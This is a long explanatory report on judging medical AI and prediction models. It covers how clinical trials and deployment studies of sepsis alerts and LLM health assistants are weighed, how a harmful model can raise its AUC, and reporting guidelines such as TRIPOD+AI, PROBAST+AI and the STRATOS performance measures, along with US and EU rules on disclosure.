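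The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared TREWS, and CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts. This figure does not estimate what a hospital would gain by installing TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. Clinicians may also confirm an alert sooner when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is well staffed, and either could improve survival. Taj and colleagues rate the risk of bias as serious.

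Before-and-after studies like the one of COMPOSER have a different weakness, which is that death rates may already be falling when the tool is introduced. *Digital innovation in healthcare* covers 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups. Three of the groups introduced a sepsis screening tool, and the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower afterwards. After adjustment for existing trends, the reduction was significant in two of the three.

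SCREEN is the largest of the randomised studies, and its alert used no machine learning. It fired when a patient had two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) within 12 hours. About 3.2% of patients died on wards with visible alerts and 3.1% on wards without them. The 15% reduction appears only after adjustment for differences between wards and periods. Adjustment was necessary because more patients in the visible-alert group had covid-19 (11.8% against 5.2%), but it makes the result depend on the statistical model. The visible-alert group also had more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, started dialysis more often and had more *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause.

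### When harm raises the AUC

Monitoring a model's AUC after deployment will not reliably show whether the model helps patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises.

Their example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with advanced cancer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hospital treats all 200 such patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. To avoid pointless treatment, it adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and stops treating anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are those who benefited most from it.

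| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Twenty more patients died when the hospital used the model to decide whom to treat, and those deaths raised the model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.80. When the hospital treated everyone, there were 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranked 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs correctly and tied on 4,000, so counting each tie as half, the AUC was 6,800 ÷ 9,600, or 0.71. When the hospital used the model to choose treatment, the model ranked 80 × 80 = 6,400 of 10,000 pairs correctly and tied on 3,200, for an AUC of 0.80.

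A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment, and a model prompts doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. It would be a mistake for a hospital to withdraw the model because of that drop.

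Checking calibration gives a better warning. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts guiding treatment, it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, predicted survival for fast-growing tumours is 40% but observed survival is 20%, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But if the hospital assumed this was ordinary drift and recalibrated the model, the predictions would match the outcomes, the AUC would still be 0.80 and the same patients would still go untreated.

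The proofs assume a single yes-or-no predictor and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. In simulations, however, it happened without extreme treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking treatments and outcomes as well as predictive performance, and regard a trial that randomises caregivers as the best test.

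### Accurate models in people's hands

Language models can also lose most of their test accuracy when people use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

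| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people given a language model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations. However, only about a third of the conditions they suggested were right, and people were poor at picking those out. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

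Models' scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. In some scenarios, models scored above 80% on related exam questions, while fewer than 20% of the people using them answered the scenario correctly. Simulated patients did better than real participants, and their results only weakly predicted how real participants did.

The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or panic. Much stronger models have replaced the 2024 ones tested. Better medical knowledge alone would not fix the problem, since the old models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. Newer models may help more if they ask better questions, but that needs testing with people.

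Access to a model may not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Are trials too slow and costly?

Developers can reply that the product tested in a trial no longer exists by the time the results appear. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) announced the results in February 2026. MASAI's final results appeared more than three years after the last woman enrolled.

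Much of that delay is avoidable. Bean and colleagues needed only eight weeks to collect their data, and most of the remaining time went to analysis and publication. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, but they had published the reduction in reading workload by 2023.

TRICORDER was also inexpensive for its size. O'Hare's *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics* reports a grant of £1.2 million, which is less than £1 for each patient registered at the practices. The researchers took the diagnoses from existing health records, so they did not have to follow up 1.5 million people individually.

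Updating a model doesn't necessarily make an old trial irrelevant. For example, a more accurate stethoscope would still have sat unused in many of the TRICORDER practices. The case against a new trial is stronger for small updates to a tool that has already passed one. A hospital could test the new version silently beside the old one and run another trial only if the alerts would go to different patients or staff, or call for a different action.

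Hospitals often introduce a new tool in stages, and randomizing the order adds almost no work. The drawback is that conditions can change during the rollout, as they did in SCREEN when the pandemic arrived partway through and changed the patients. Leaving a random half of the wards without the alert until the end of the trial would have made the two groups easier to compare.

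## What do the reporting guidelines ask a paper to state?

Reporting guidelines are checklists of the details a paper should include. Few models reach a trial, so readers usually have to judge a model from the paper that presents it. The statistician Gary Collins points out in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) that a paper is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place. If the paper leaves out how many test patients had the condition, or when staff recorded each predictor, nobody outside the team can tell whether the AUC is inflated.

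### A guideline for each type of study

Which guideline applies depends on what the researchers did with the model.

| Type of study | Guideline | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a prediction model or measuring its performance | TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Replaces TRIPOD 2015 |
| Measuring the accuracy of an AI diagnostic test | STARD-AI | 2025 | Extends STARD 2015 |
| Early live use by a few clinicians | DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Covers safety and how people use the tool |
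| Protocol for a trial | SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Adds 15 items to SPIRIT |
| Report of a trial | CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Adds 14 items to CONSORT |
| Developing or testing a language model for healthcare | TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | "Living" guideline, open to revision |

The counts for the two trial guidelines come from *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review. Its description of STARD-AI as still in development is out of date.

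TRIPOD+AI is the most relevant reporting guideline for AUC and accuracy figures. Collins and colleagues drafted 65 candidate items and surveyed researchers, clinicians, journal editors, regulators and patients in two rounds, with 170 and then 200 respondents. They generally kept an item if at least 70% of respondents rated it desirable or essential, and participants in an online meeting voted on 17 items that were new, reworded or still disputed. The final checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems, and applies equally to regression and machine learning. It was not written with language models in mind, so *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers them.

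TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI overlap, because a model that makes a diagnosis is also a diagnostic test. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* places software that detects root fractures on a scan under STARD-AI, and a model that predicts how a lesion will behave under TRIPOD+AI.

The first item on *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* calls for at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, so "AUC 0.91" would satisfy that part of it. TRIPOD+AI's title item instead calls for the target population and the outcome, which better helps readers judge whether the figure applies to their own patients. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions for authors.

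### The items that bear on inflated figures

Collins and colleagues also wrote a longer version, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024), with several bullet points under each item. Many of the safeguards against inflated figures appear only there. The word "leakage", for example, does not appear in the 27 items of the short version. Item 12a of the short version asks authors how they used their data and whether they split it. A team that split brain scans by slice could answer truthfully without mentioning that the same patients were on both sides of the split. The expanded version asks authors to confirm that no patient's records cross the split.

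The following items are the most useful to someone checking a performance figure.

**Data sources and participants (5a, 6b, 20a).** A paper should state where the development and test patients came from, who was eligible, how many had the outcome, and why the data represent the patients the model is intended for. Readers can then see whether, for example, half of the test set was ill or the healthy participants were volunteers.

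**Sample size (10, 21).** Authors are asked to justify the size of the development data and the test set separately, even if they used every record they had, and to give the number of patients and outcomes in each analysis. If a paper doesn't report a confidence interval for the AUC, readers can use the test-set counts to work out a rough one.

**Class imbalance (13).** Authors who rebalanced their data state why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

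**Performance (12e, 23a).** The short checklist asks authors to specify their measures and report each with a confidence interval. The expanded checklist asks for at least discrimination, which AUC measures, and calibration, including a calibration plot. It also asks authors to state which data each figure came from, so a team with an apparent AUC of 0.86 and a corrected AUC of 0.81 would have to label the 0.86 as apparent if they quoted it.

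**Differences between development and test data (16, 20c).** The guidelines ask authors to identify differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Authors testing an existing model should also compare the development and test patients, ideally in a table. Such a comparison helped explain why the model for thirst after surgery was poorly calibrated.

### Which causes a reader could spot

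For each cause of inflated or misleading figures, the table lists the items that would help a reader notice it. A dagger (†) means the relevant detail appears only in the expanded checklist.

| Cause | TRIPOD+AI items | Could a reader spot it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the development patients | 12c, 23a† | Yes |
| Too few patients for the number of candidate predictors | 9a, 10, 21 | Yes |
| Tuning and testing on the same patients | 12c† | Yes |
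| Same patient in the training and test data | 12a†, 12c† | Yes |
| Oversampling before the split | 12a†, 13 | Partly |
| Predictors recorded after the outcome | 9b | Yes |
| Shortcuts in images | 5a, 20b | Partly |
| Small test set | 10, 21, 23a | Yes |
| Reporting the best of several models or thresholds | 12c†, 15, 18c | Partly |
| Weak comparison model | None | **No** |
| Disappointing results left unpublished | None | **No** |
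| Balanced or hand-picked test patients | 5a, 6b, 20a | Yes |
| Wrong predicted risks | 12e†, 23a† | Yes |
| No better than a simple rule | 12e | Partly |
| Worse performance in other hospitals or later years | 16, 20c | Partly |
| Choice of which repeated scores to count | 12c†, 21† | Partly |
| Clinicians not acting on the predictions | None | **No** |

"Yes" assumes the authors complete the item honestly and in full. "Partly" usually means a reader would find a clue but not the answer. For example, item 13 covers how authors oversampled, but not specifically whether they did so before or after splitting the data. A reader might learn from items 5a and 20b that most of the ill patients came from one hospital, but no item calls for a test of whether the model is recognising the hospital. For sepsis alerts, the expanded checklist covers the number of patients when each has many records, but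 not whether the AUC was calculated from one score per stay or all of them.

No item reveals a weak comparison model, because item 12e covers how authors compared their models but not which models they should have built. A team could complete the whole checklist after comparing its combined model with a scan-only model, without ever building one from routine clinical records. The checklist also can't help with studies that were never written up. Registration (item 18d) would leave a record of an abandoned study, but authors can satisfy the item by stating that they did not register.

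Several other items also ask only for disclosure. Item 18c, for example, asks for the study protocol or a statement that there wasn't one. TRIPOD+AI covers how authors report their research, not how they do it, so a paper can follow it completely and still describe a bad study.

### What belongs in the abstract

Many readers see only the abstract, and TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for it. The abstract should give the data source, the eligibility criteria and setting, the outcome and its time horizon, the numbers of participants and outcomes, the performance estimates with confidence intervals, and the registration number. If the paper develops a model, the abstract should also name the method of internal validation.

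The numbers of participants and outcomes are especially useful because readers can use them to calculate the accuracy of a model that flags nobody and to see how many cases the AUC is based on.

But the abstract checklist doesn't ask authors to label a figure as apparent, internal or external, or to name the threshold behind an accuracy or a PPV. It lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples of what to measure, so an abstract could meet the performance items with just an AUC and its interval, which don't show whether the predicted risks are right.

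### Judging the study itself

The main tool for judging the methods of prediction model studies is *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a 2019 version. It has 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how the team measured its performance. The reviewer answers each one on a scale from "yes" to "no", then rates concerns about the study as low, high or unclear.

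Suppose a team oversamples its patients, then splits the data into training and test sets and reports an AUC of 0.95. The team complies with item 13 of TRIPOD+AI if it describes exactly what it did. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI would ask whether the team tested the model on data without any correction for imbalance and whether it avoided leakage between the two sets. The team did neither, so the AUC is at high risk of bias.

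Other questions cover whether the predictors would be available when clinicians use the model, whether the authors relied only on apparent performance, and whether they repeated every modelling step in each resample. Reviewers also consider whether the study used appropriate performance measures, such as calibration, discrimination and net benefit.

Moons and colleagues separate the quality of a model from the risk of bias in its performance figures. They compare a model to a drug, which a company develops once but researchers can test many times. A model built on 200 patients may be poor, but if another team tests it properly on 5,000 new patients, the low AUC they find is trustworthy. Imprecision is also separate from bias, since an AUC from a small test set can be unbiased and still have a wide confidence interval.

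The ratings leave room for judgement, so a single "no" doesn't automatically put a study at high risk. Reviewers may also give a lower risk rating to a model with no external test if its developers used a large data set and validated it internally. A "high" rating doesn't show whether the AUC is too high by 0.01 or by 0.30. Like TRIPOD+AI, the tool has no question about whether the comparison model was strong.

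QUADAS-3 is the equivalent tool for diagnostic accuracy studies. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, reviewers may need to assess several estimates from one study separately. That would suit the Mass General Brigham sepsis study, which produced several AUCs for one model.

### Four things to report

TRIPOD+AI leaves authors to choose most of their measures. STRATOS, an international group of statisticians who write guidance on analysing observational data, gives more specific advice. Van Calster and colleagues published its recommendations on performance measures in final form in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. They consider four things essential.

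| What to report | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AUC | Does the model rank patients with the condition above patients without it? |
| Calibration plot | Are the predicted risks right, from the lowest to the highest? |
| Net benefit with a decision curve | Would decisions be better than with a simple rule, at thresholds clinicians would use? |
| Distribution of predicted risks by outcome | What risks does the model give to patients with the condition, and to patients without it? |

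If the AUC is poor, the developers may need better predictors. If the calibration plot is poor, they may need to recalibrate the model and find out how the new patients or measurements differ. The decision curve helps clinicians and patients decide whether to use the model at all, which they can't determine from a good AUC and good calibration alone.

The distribution of predicted risks is the least familiar of the four. For the invented ward of ten, it would be two rows of dots, one for the patients who deteriorated (12%, 30%, 55% and 80%) and one for the others (2%, 5%, 8%, 15%, 25% and 60%). In the ADNEX test set, most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while those of women with cancer were more spread out, mostly from moderate to high.

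This plot reveals some problems immediately. If a model's predicted risks were all 100 times too low, every dot would be at 1% or below. The plot also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. If surgeons disagree about whether to act at 5% or 40% but few women have a predicted risk between those values, the disagreement affects few patients.

Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with negative predictive value (its counterpart for unflagged patients), as additions to the four. They consider the ROC curve optional, since it adds little to the AUC and doesn't make the thresholds easy to see. For internal validation, they accept the calibration slope in place of a full plot.

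Three of the four are plots, which don't fit in an abstract and are hard to combine across studies. Authors should therefore also report the observed-to-expected ratio and the calibration slope with their intervals, although Van Calster and colleagues call these numbers non-essential.

The two sets of advice also conflict on confidence intervals. The expanded TRIPOD+AI checklist asks for one on every performance measure, but Van Calster and colleagues, like Vickers and colleagues, make an exception for net benefit.

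### Where machine-learning advice differs

When an outcome is rare, some machine-learning researchers recommend other measures, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUC and F1. Others favour the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the model's flags and the actual outcomes. It runs from −1 to 1, and its supporters argue that it gives the most complete summary of a two-by-two table.

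Van Calster and colleagues advise against all four for models that support medical decisions. For example, when the researchers recalibrated the ADNEX model, its MCC at the 10% threshold fell from 0.63 to 0.48, although the predicted risks were closer to the truth and the net benefit was practically the same. MCC doesn't account for surgeons' willingness to accept more false alarms in exchange for finding more cancers.

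F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX has an F1 of 0.82 for detecting cancer, but the same 894 predictions give an F1 of 0.76 for detecting benign tumours.

The case for the machine-learning measures is stronger in lesion detection, where nobody can count true negatives. Researchers comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold can't calculate a meaningful net benefit, but the Brier score is a better choice for them than F1.

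### "AUC 0.91", rewritten

A paper could truthfully summarise the ADNEX test as "AUC 0.91". Here is a fuller results statement with the same data:

> We tested ADNEX, unchanged, on 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour and joined the study between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 434 (49%) had cancer. The developers had used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The AUC was 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93). The predicted risks were too low on average, adding up to about 353 cancers, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23 (1.17 to 1.29). The calibration slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05). At a risk threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, and missed 20 cancers. Sensitivity was 95% (93% to 97%), specificity 64% (60% to 69%) and PPV 72% (68% to 75%). Among the women it did not flag, 94% (91% to 96%) had benign tumours. Net benefit at that threshold was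 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman advanced surgery. This is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women (roughly 0.4 to 2.5) with no extra false alarms. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none at all thresholds from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable.

The calibration plot, the decision curve and the distribution of predicted risks would go beside it.

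The first paragraph shows that the AUC comes from later patients and that cancer is far more common in the test set than in a general clinic, so a family doctor would know not to expect a PPV of 72%. From the second, a hospital would know to check the predicted risks on its own patients before acting on them. The last shows that the gain over operating on everyone is modest, which a reader couldn't tell from the AUC of 0.91.

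An abstract needs a shorter version:

> In 894 women who had surgery for an ovarian tumour, the ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.93) but underestimated risk, predicting about 353 cancers when 434 were found. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, using ADNEX at a 10% risk threshold was equivalent to avoiding 13 unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any cancers.

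The phrase "equivalent to" is important here, because ADNEX did miss 20 cancers. An abstract with room for another sentence should include that number.

Authors can also let readers calculate performance measures that a results statement leaves out. Van Calster and colleagues posted their code online with the predicted risk and outcome for each of the 894 women, although privacy rules prevented them from sharing the full records. From these data, a surgeon who would act at a predicted risk of 15% instead of 10% can calculate the sensitivity, PPV and net benefit at that threshold.

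## Have the guidelines changed what is published?

Few papers report a model as fully as the ADNEX statement above. TRIPOD, the original guideline for prediction models, appeared in 2015, and TRIPOD+AI followed in April 2024. Researchers who compared papers from before and after each guideline found little change in how complete the reporting was. After the 2015 guideline, however, more authors checked whether their predicted risks matched observed outcomes.

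### Before and after TRIPOD

*TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compared prediction-model papers in the seven general medical journals with the highest impact factors. A paper got credit for an item only if it covered every part of that item.

| | 2012–2014 (32 papers) | 2016–2017 (38 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of TRIPOD items covered | 74% | 76% |
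| Reported AUC or a similar measure | 91% | 100% |
| Reported calibration | 66% | 87% |
| Described the patients fully | 50% | 37% |
| Gave all the required details in the abstract | 16% | 8% |

The interval for the change in the average runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 7. Sixteen items improved and 17 got worse.

The rise in calibration reporting is the most encouraging result, and the number of papers with a decision curve or similar analysis also rose, from two to seven. But TRIPOD may not have caused either change. Methodologists published several series of advice on prediction models in the same period, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from TRIPOD's. Later papers that didn't cite TRIPOD also covered 76% of TRIPOD's items. This fits a general trend, although authors can follow a guideline, or have a reviewer who does, without citing it.

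These journals already had high standards, so their papers had less room to improve, and two years is a short time for a guideline to spread. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) covered papers from 37 clinical fields, published just before TRIPOD came out. Repeating that survey today would be a better test.

### Journals that require the checklist

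Three of the seven journals (The BMJ, JAMA and PLOS Medicine) required authors to submit a completed checklist, but their papers were no more complete than those in the other four. This is weak evidence against the requirement, because the researchers looked up the journals' rules later and did not know which rules applied in 2016 and 2017. Only five papers included a completed checklist, and even those covered just 80% of the items.

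The evidence from other guidelines is mixed. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues note that journals endorsing CONSORT, for trials, and STARD, for diagnostic tests, published more complete reports than other journals did, but journals endorsing a guideline for tumour marker studies did not. Endorsing journals may already have had stricter editors, which could explain the more complete reports. A journal could test whether enforcement works by having editors check a random half of its manuscripts against the guideline's checklist.

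### After TRIPOD+AI

*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared abstracts of orthopaedic AI papers, including ones on joint replacement, from the 18 months before and after the guideline appeared.

| Reported in the abstract | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| A performance measure | 97% | 98% |
| Number of participants | 82% | 75% |
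| Number of patients with the outcome | 36% | 44% |
| Performance with a confidence interval or similar | 19% | 17% |
| Registration number | 0.5% | 1% |

None of the changes was statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the counts, reporting of confidence intervals is unlikely to have improved by more than about 5 percentage points. Reporting of outcome numbers could have risen by anything from zero to 17 points.

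Many of the later papers were probably written before the guideline existed, so 18 months may be too soon to see an effect. Singh was also the only person who rated the abstracts, and did not check the full papers, where the missing numbers may appear.

### Old papers, new checklists

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies. The 22 machine-learning studies covered 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items on average, and the 31 conventional ones covered 38.1% of the TRIPOD items, a difference of 9.7 percentage points (interval 4.1 to 15.4).

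This doesn't show that machine-learning researchers write worse reports, because the reviewers assessed the two groups with different checklists. For example, 30 of the 31 conventional studies met the item on interpreting the results, but none of the 22 machine-learning studies met its counterpart. The machine-learning item also covers fairness between patient groups, which probably explains most of that gap. All 53 studies date from 2020 to 2023, before the machine-learning checklist was published, so none of the machine-learning teams could have read it.

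The review is more convincing about missing information that any reader would need. None of the 53 studies fully justified its sample size, and none had a complete abstract. Sixteen included a statement that they followed TRIPOD, and seven included a completed checklist. Only four appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to authors.

Averages from different reviews are hard to compare because reviewers vary in strictness. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60% across 28 studies, and rates all 28 abstracts as compliant. *Evaluating methodological quality of prognostic prediction models on patient-reported outcome measurements*, which covers hip and knee replacement, reports 58% to 70% adherence to TRIPOD, depending on the type of study. A higher score in a later review therefore shows improvement only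 if the same people rated both sets of papers by the same rules.

Counting which performance measures studies report leaves less room for judgement. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) did this for 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in intensive-care patients with sepsis.

| Reported in the study | Number of studies (of 75) |
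|---|---|
| AUC | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| Decision curve or other assessment of clinical utility | 37 |
| External validation | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |

The figures for calibration and utility are high partly because the criteria were lenient. Mazza and colleagues accepted a general statement about calibration, and they counted online calculators and web tools as clinical utility, though these don't show that anyone would make better decisions. They judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. In joint replacement, *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* found an even lower rate of calibration, in 27 of 172 publications. That number is a minimum because the review counted only publications where calibration was clearly present.

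### Complete reports of bad studies

Critics of reporting guidelines argue that a completely reported study can still be badly designed, and that authors can tick a checklist item without meeting it. The five papers with completed checklists support the second criticism, though five is a small number.

Gary Collins and Karel Moons, who helped write TRIPOD, were on the team for the 2020 comparison. The team accepts that a poorly developed model can score highly for reporting and a good one can score badly. They answer that reporting is separate from methods, and that a complete report lets others judge the methods. For example, one sentence in each of the preterm birth papers described earlier could have settled whether the team oversampled before splitting the data.

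To address box-ticking, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues want journals to publish each completed checklist and have editors and reviewers check it. They think training researchers to use the checklist is even more important. Both measures would help people who read the methods section, but a doctor who reads only the abstract would still see a high AUC and a confident conclusion.

### Spin

Researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that leads readers to misinterpret a study's findings or overestimate how well they would apply to other patients. *Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Models for Healthcare‐Associated Infection Prediction* is the protocol for a planned review that will use a framework called SPIN-PM to look for spin in prediction-model papers.

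Reviewers can detect some spin by comparing a paper's conclusions with its results, as Feng did for multimodal models. The label "external validation" can also mislead. In the joint replacement review, 8 of 150 publications applied it to a design that did not meet the review's definition.

Other spin can't be detected without a record of the original plan. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* could compare only the methods and results sections of each paper, because the studies did not report protocols or registrations. If a team planned to report one measure, then rewrote its methods section around a more flattering one, this comparison would miss the change.

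Journals could reduce spin by tying the wording of an abstract to the evidence. An editor could allow "clinically useful" only if the model had a higher net benefit than the simple rules at thresholds that clinicians would use, and "improves outcomes" only if a study had compared patients treated with and without the model. This would be easier to enforce than a 52-part checklist because the editor would check only a few phrases.

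### Registered plans

Registration creates a public record of a study before the results exist, so readers can find out whether the study switched measures or was never published. *Planned but ever published?* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) found 928 prediction-model studies on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and estimated that about 27% of such studies publish their model within ten years of starting.

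When White and colleagues downloaded the records, 35% of the studies were still recruiting and only 27% were marked as complete. The search may also have missed papers that don't mention their registration number. We therefore can't conclude that teams hid the 73% with no paper found because the models did badly. But without the registry, nobody would know how many of these studies existed.

Many entries were too vague or too late to prevent selective reporting. Of the 704 studies that developed a model, 252 mentioned validation, and fewer than half of those specified the method. Of the 928 records, 74 described a study that was already complete when the team registered it.

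### Shared code and models

Outsiders can use shared code to check for leakage that isn't evident from the text, and they can test a shared model on their own patients. In the COVID-19 review, 44 of the 53 studies appeared in journals with a policy on data sharing, and 21 of those policies also covered code. But only 7 of the 22 machine-learning studies met the item on code. Only 42% of studies made the final model fully available, so other teams could not have tested most of the models without the developers' help.

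When a team shares its code, outsiders can often read how it split the data but can't rerun the analysis, because patient records are usually confidential. Publishing the predicted risk and outcome for each test patient, as the ADNEX researchers did, is a good compromise, though it doesn't let outsiders detect data leakage.

### Independent testing

Developers could submit a finished model to an independent centre, which would test it on patients whose records the developers had never seen. This would prevent them from tuning the model on the test set or reporting only a lucky split of the data, and the centre could publish poor results as well as good ones.

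The organisers of the 2019 sepsis competition did something similar by hiding one hospital's data from competitors. The models' warnings worked poorly at that hospital, which the developers' own AUCs would not have shown.

Such a centre would need to limit how often a team could submit a model, or developers could gradually tune their models to the hidden patients. Its results would also apply only to patients like its own, so hospitals would still need local checks.

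Independent checks are also useful after a product goes into service. Medicare, the US public insurer, is piloting AI tools that help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

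### Disclosure rules for products

Reporting guidelines apply to papers, but hospitals often buy models that have no paper. In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about that tool. These include its intended population, the data its developers used, how they validated it and how well it performs.

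On 26 October 2026, ONC finalised a rule, HTI-5, that will remove that requirement from 28 December, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule also cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Landi (2026) notes in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC dropped much of the overhaul it had proposed in December 2025 but still abolished the AI disclosures, or "model cards". Pennic (2026) also describes their removal in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

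ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The estimated $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, not just the model cards.

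A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not for clinicians at the bedside. This is a strong objection, because a committee needs to read a card only once to learn that a vendor tested its model on patients very different from the hospital's own. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power with a large vendor.

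The FDA's rules also leave gaps. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside its device review, and the summaries it publishes for devices it does review vary in detail. Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The company's summary must describe clinical tests if the FDA relied on them in its decision, but federal regulations don't require an AUC with a confidence interval, a calibration plot or a net benefit. A company may also skip the summary and promise to supply the safety and effectiveness information on request.

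In principle, the European Union's AI Act goes further than the guidelines. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to state the system's level of accuracy and the measures used in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess under EU device law. The Act doesn't specify which measures to use, so a provider could state an AUC and leave out calibration.

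The 2024 text of the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, a hospital choosing a product in late 2026 can't yet rely on the Act for accuracy figures and has to ask the vendor for them.
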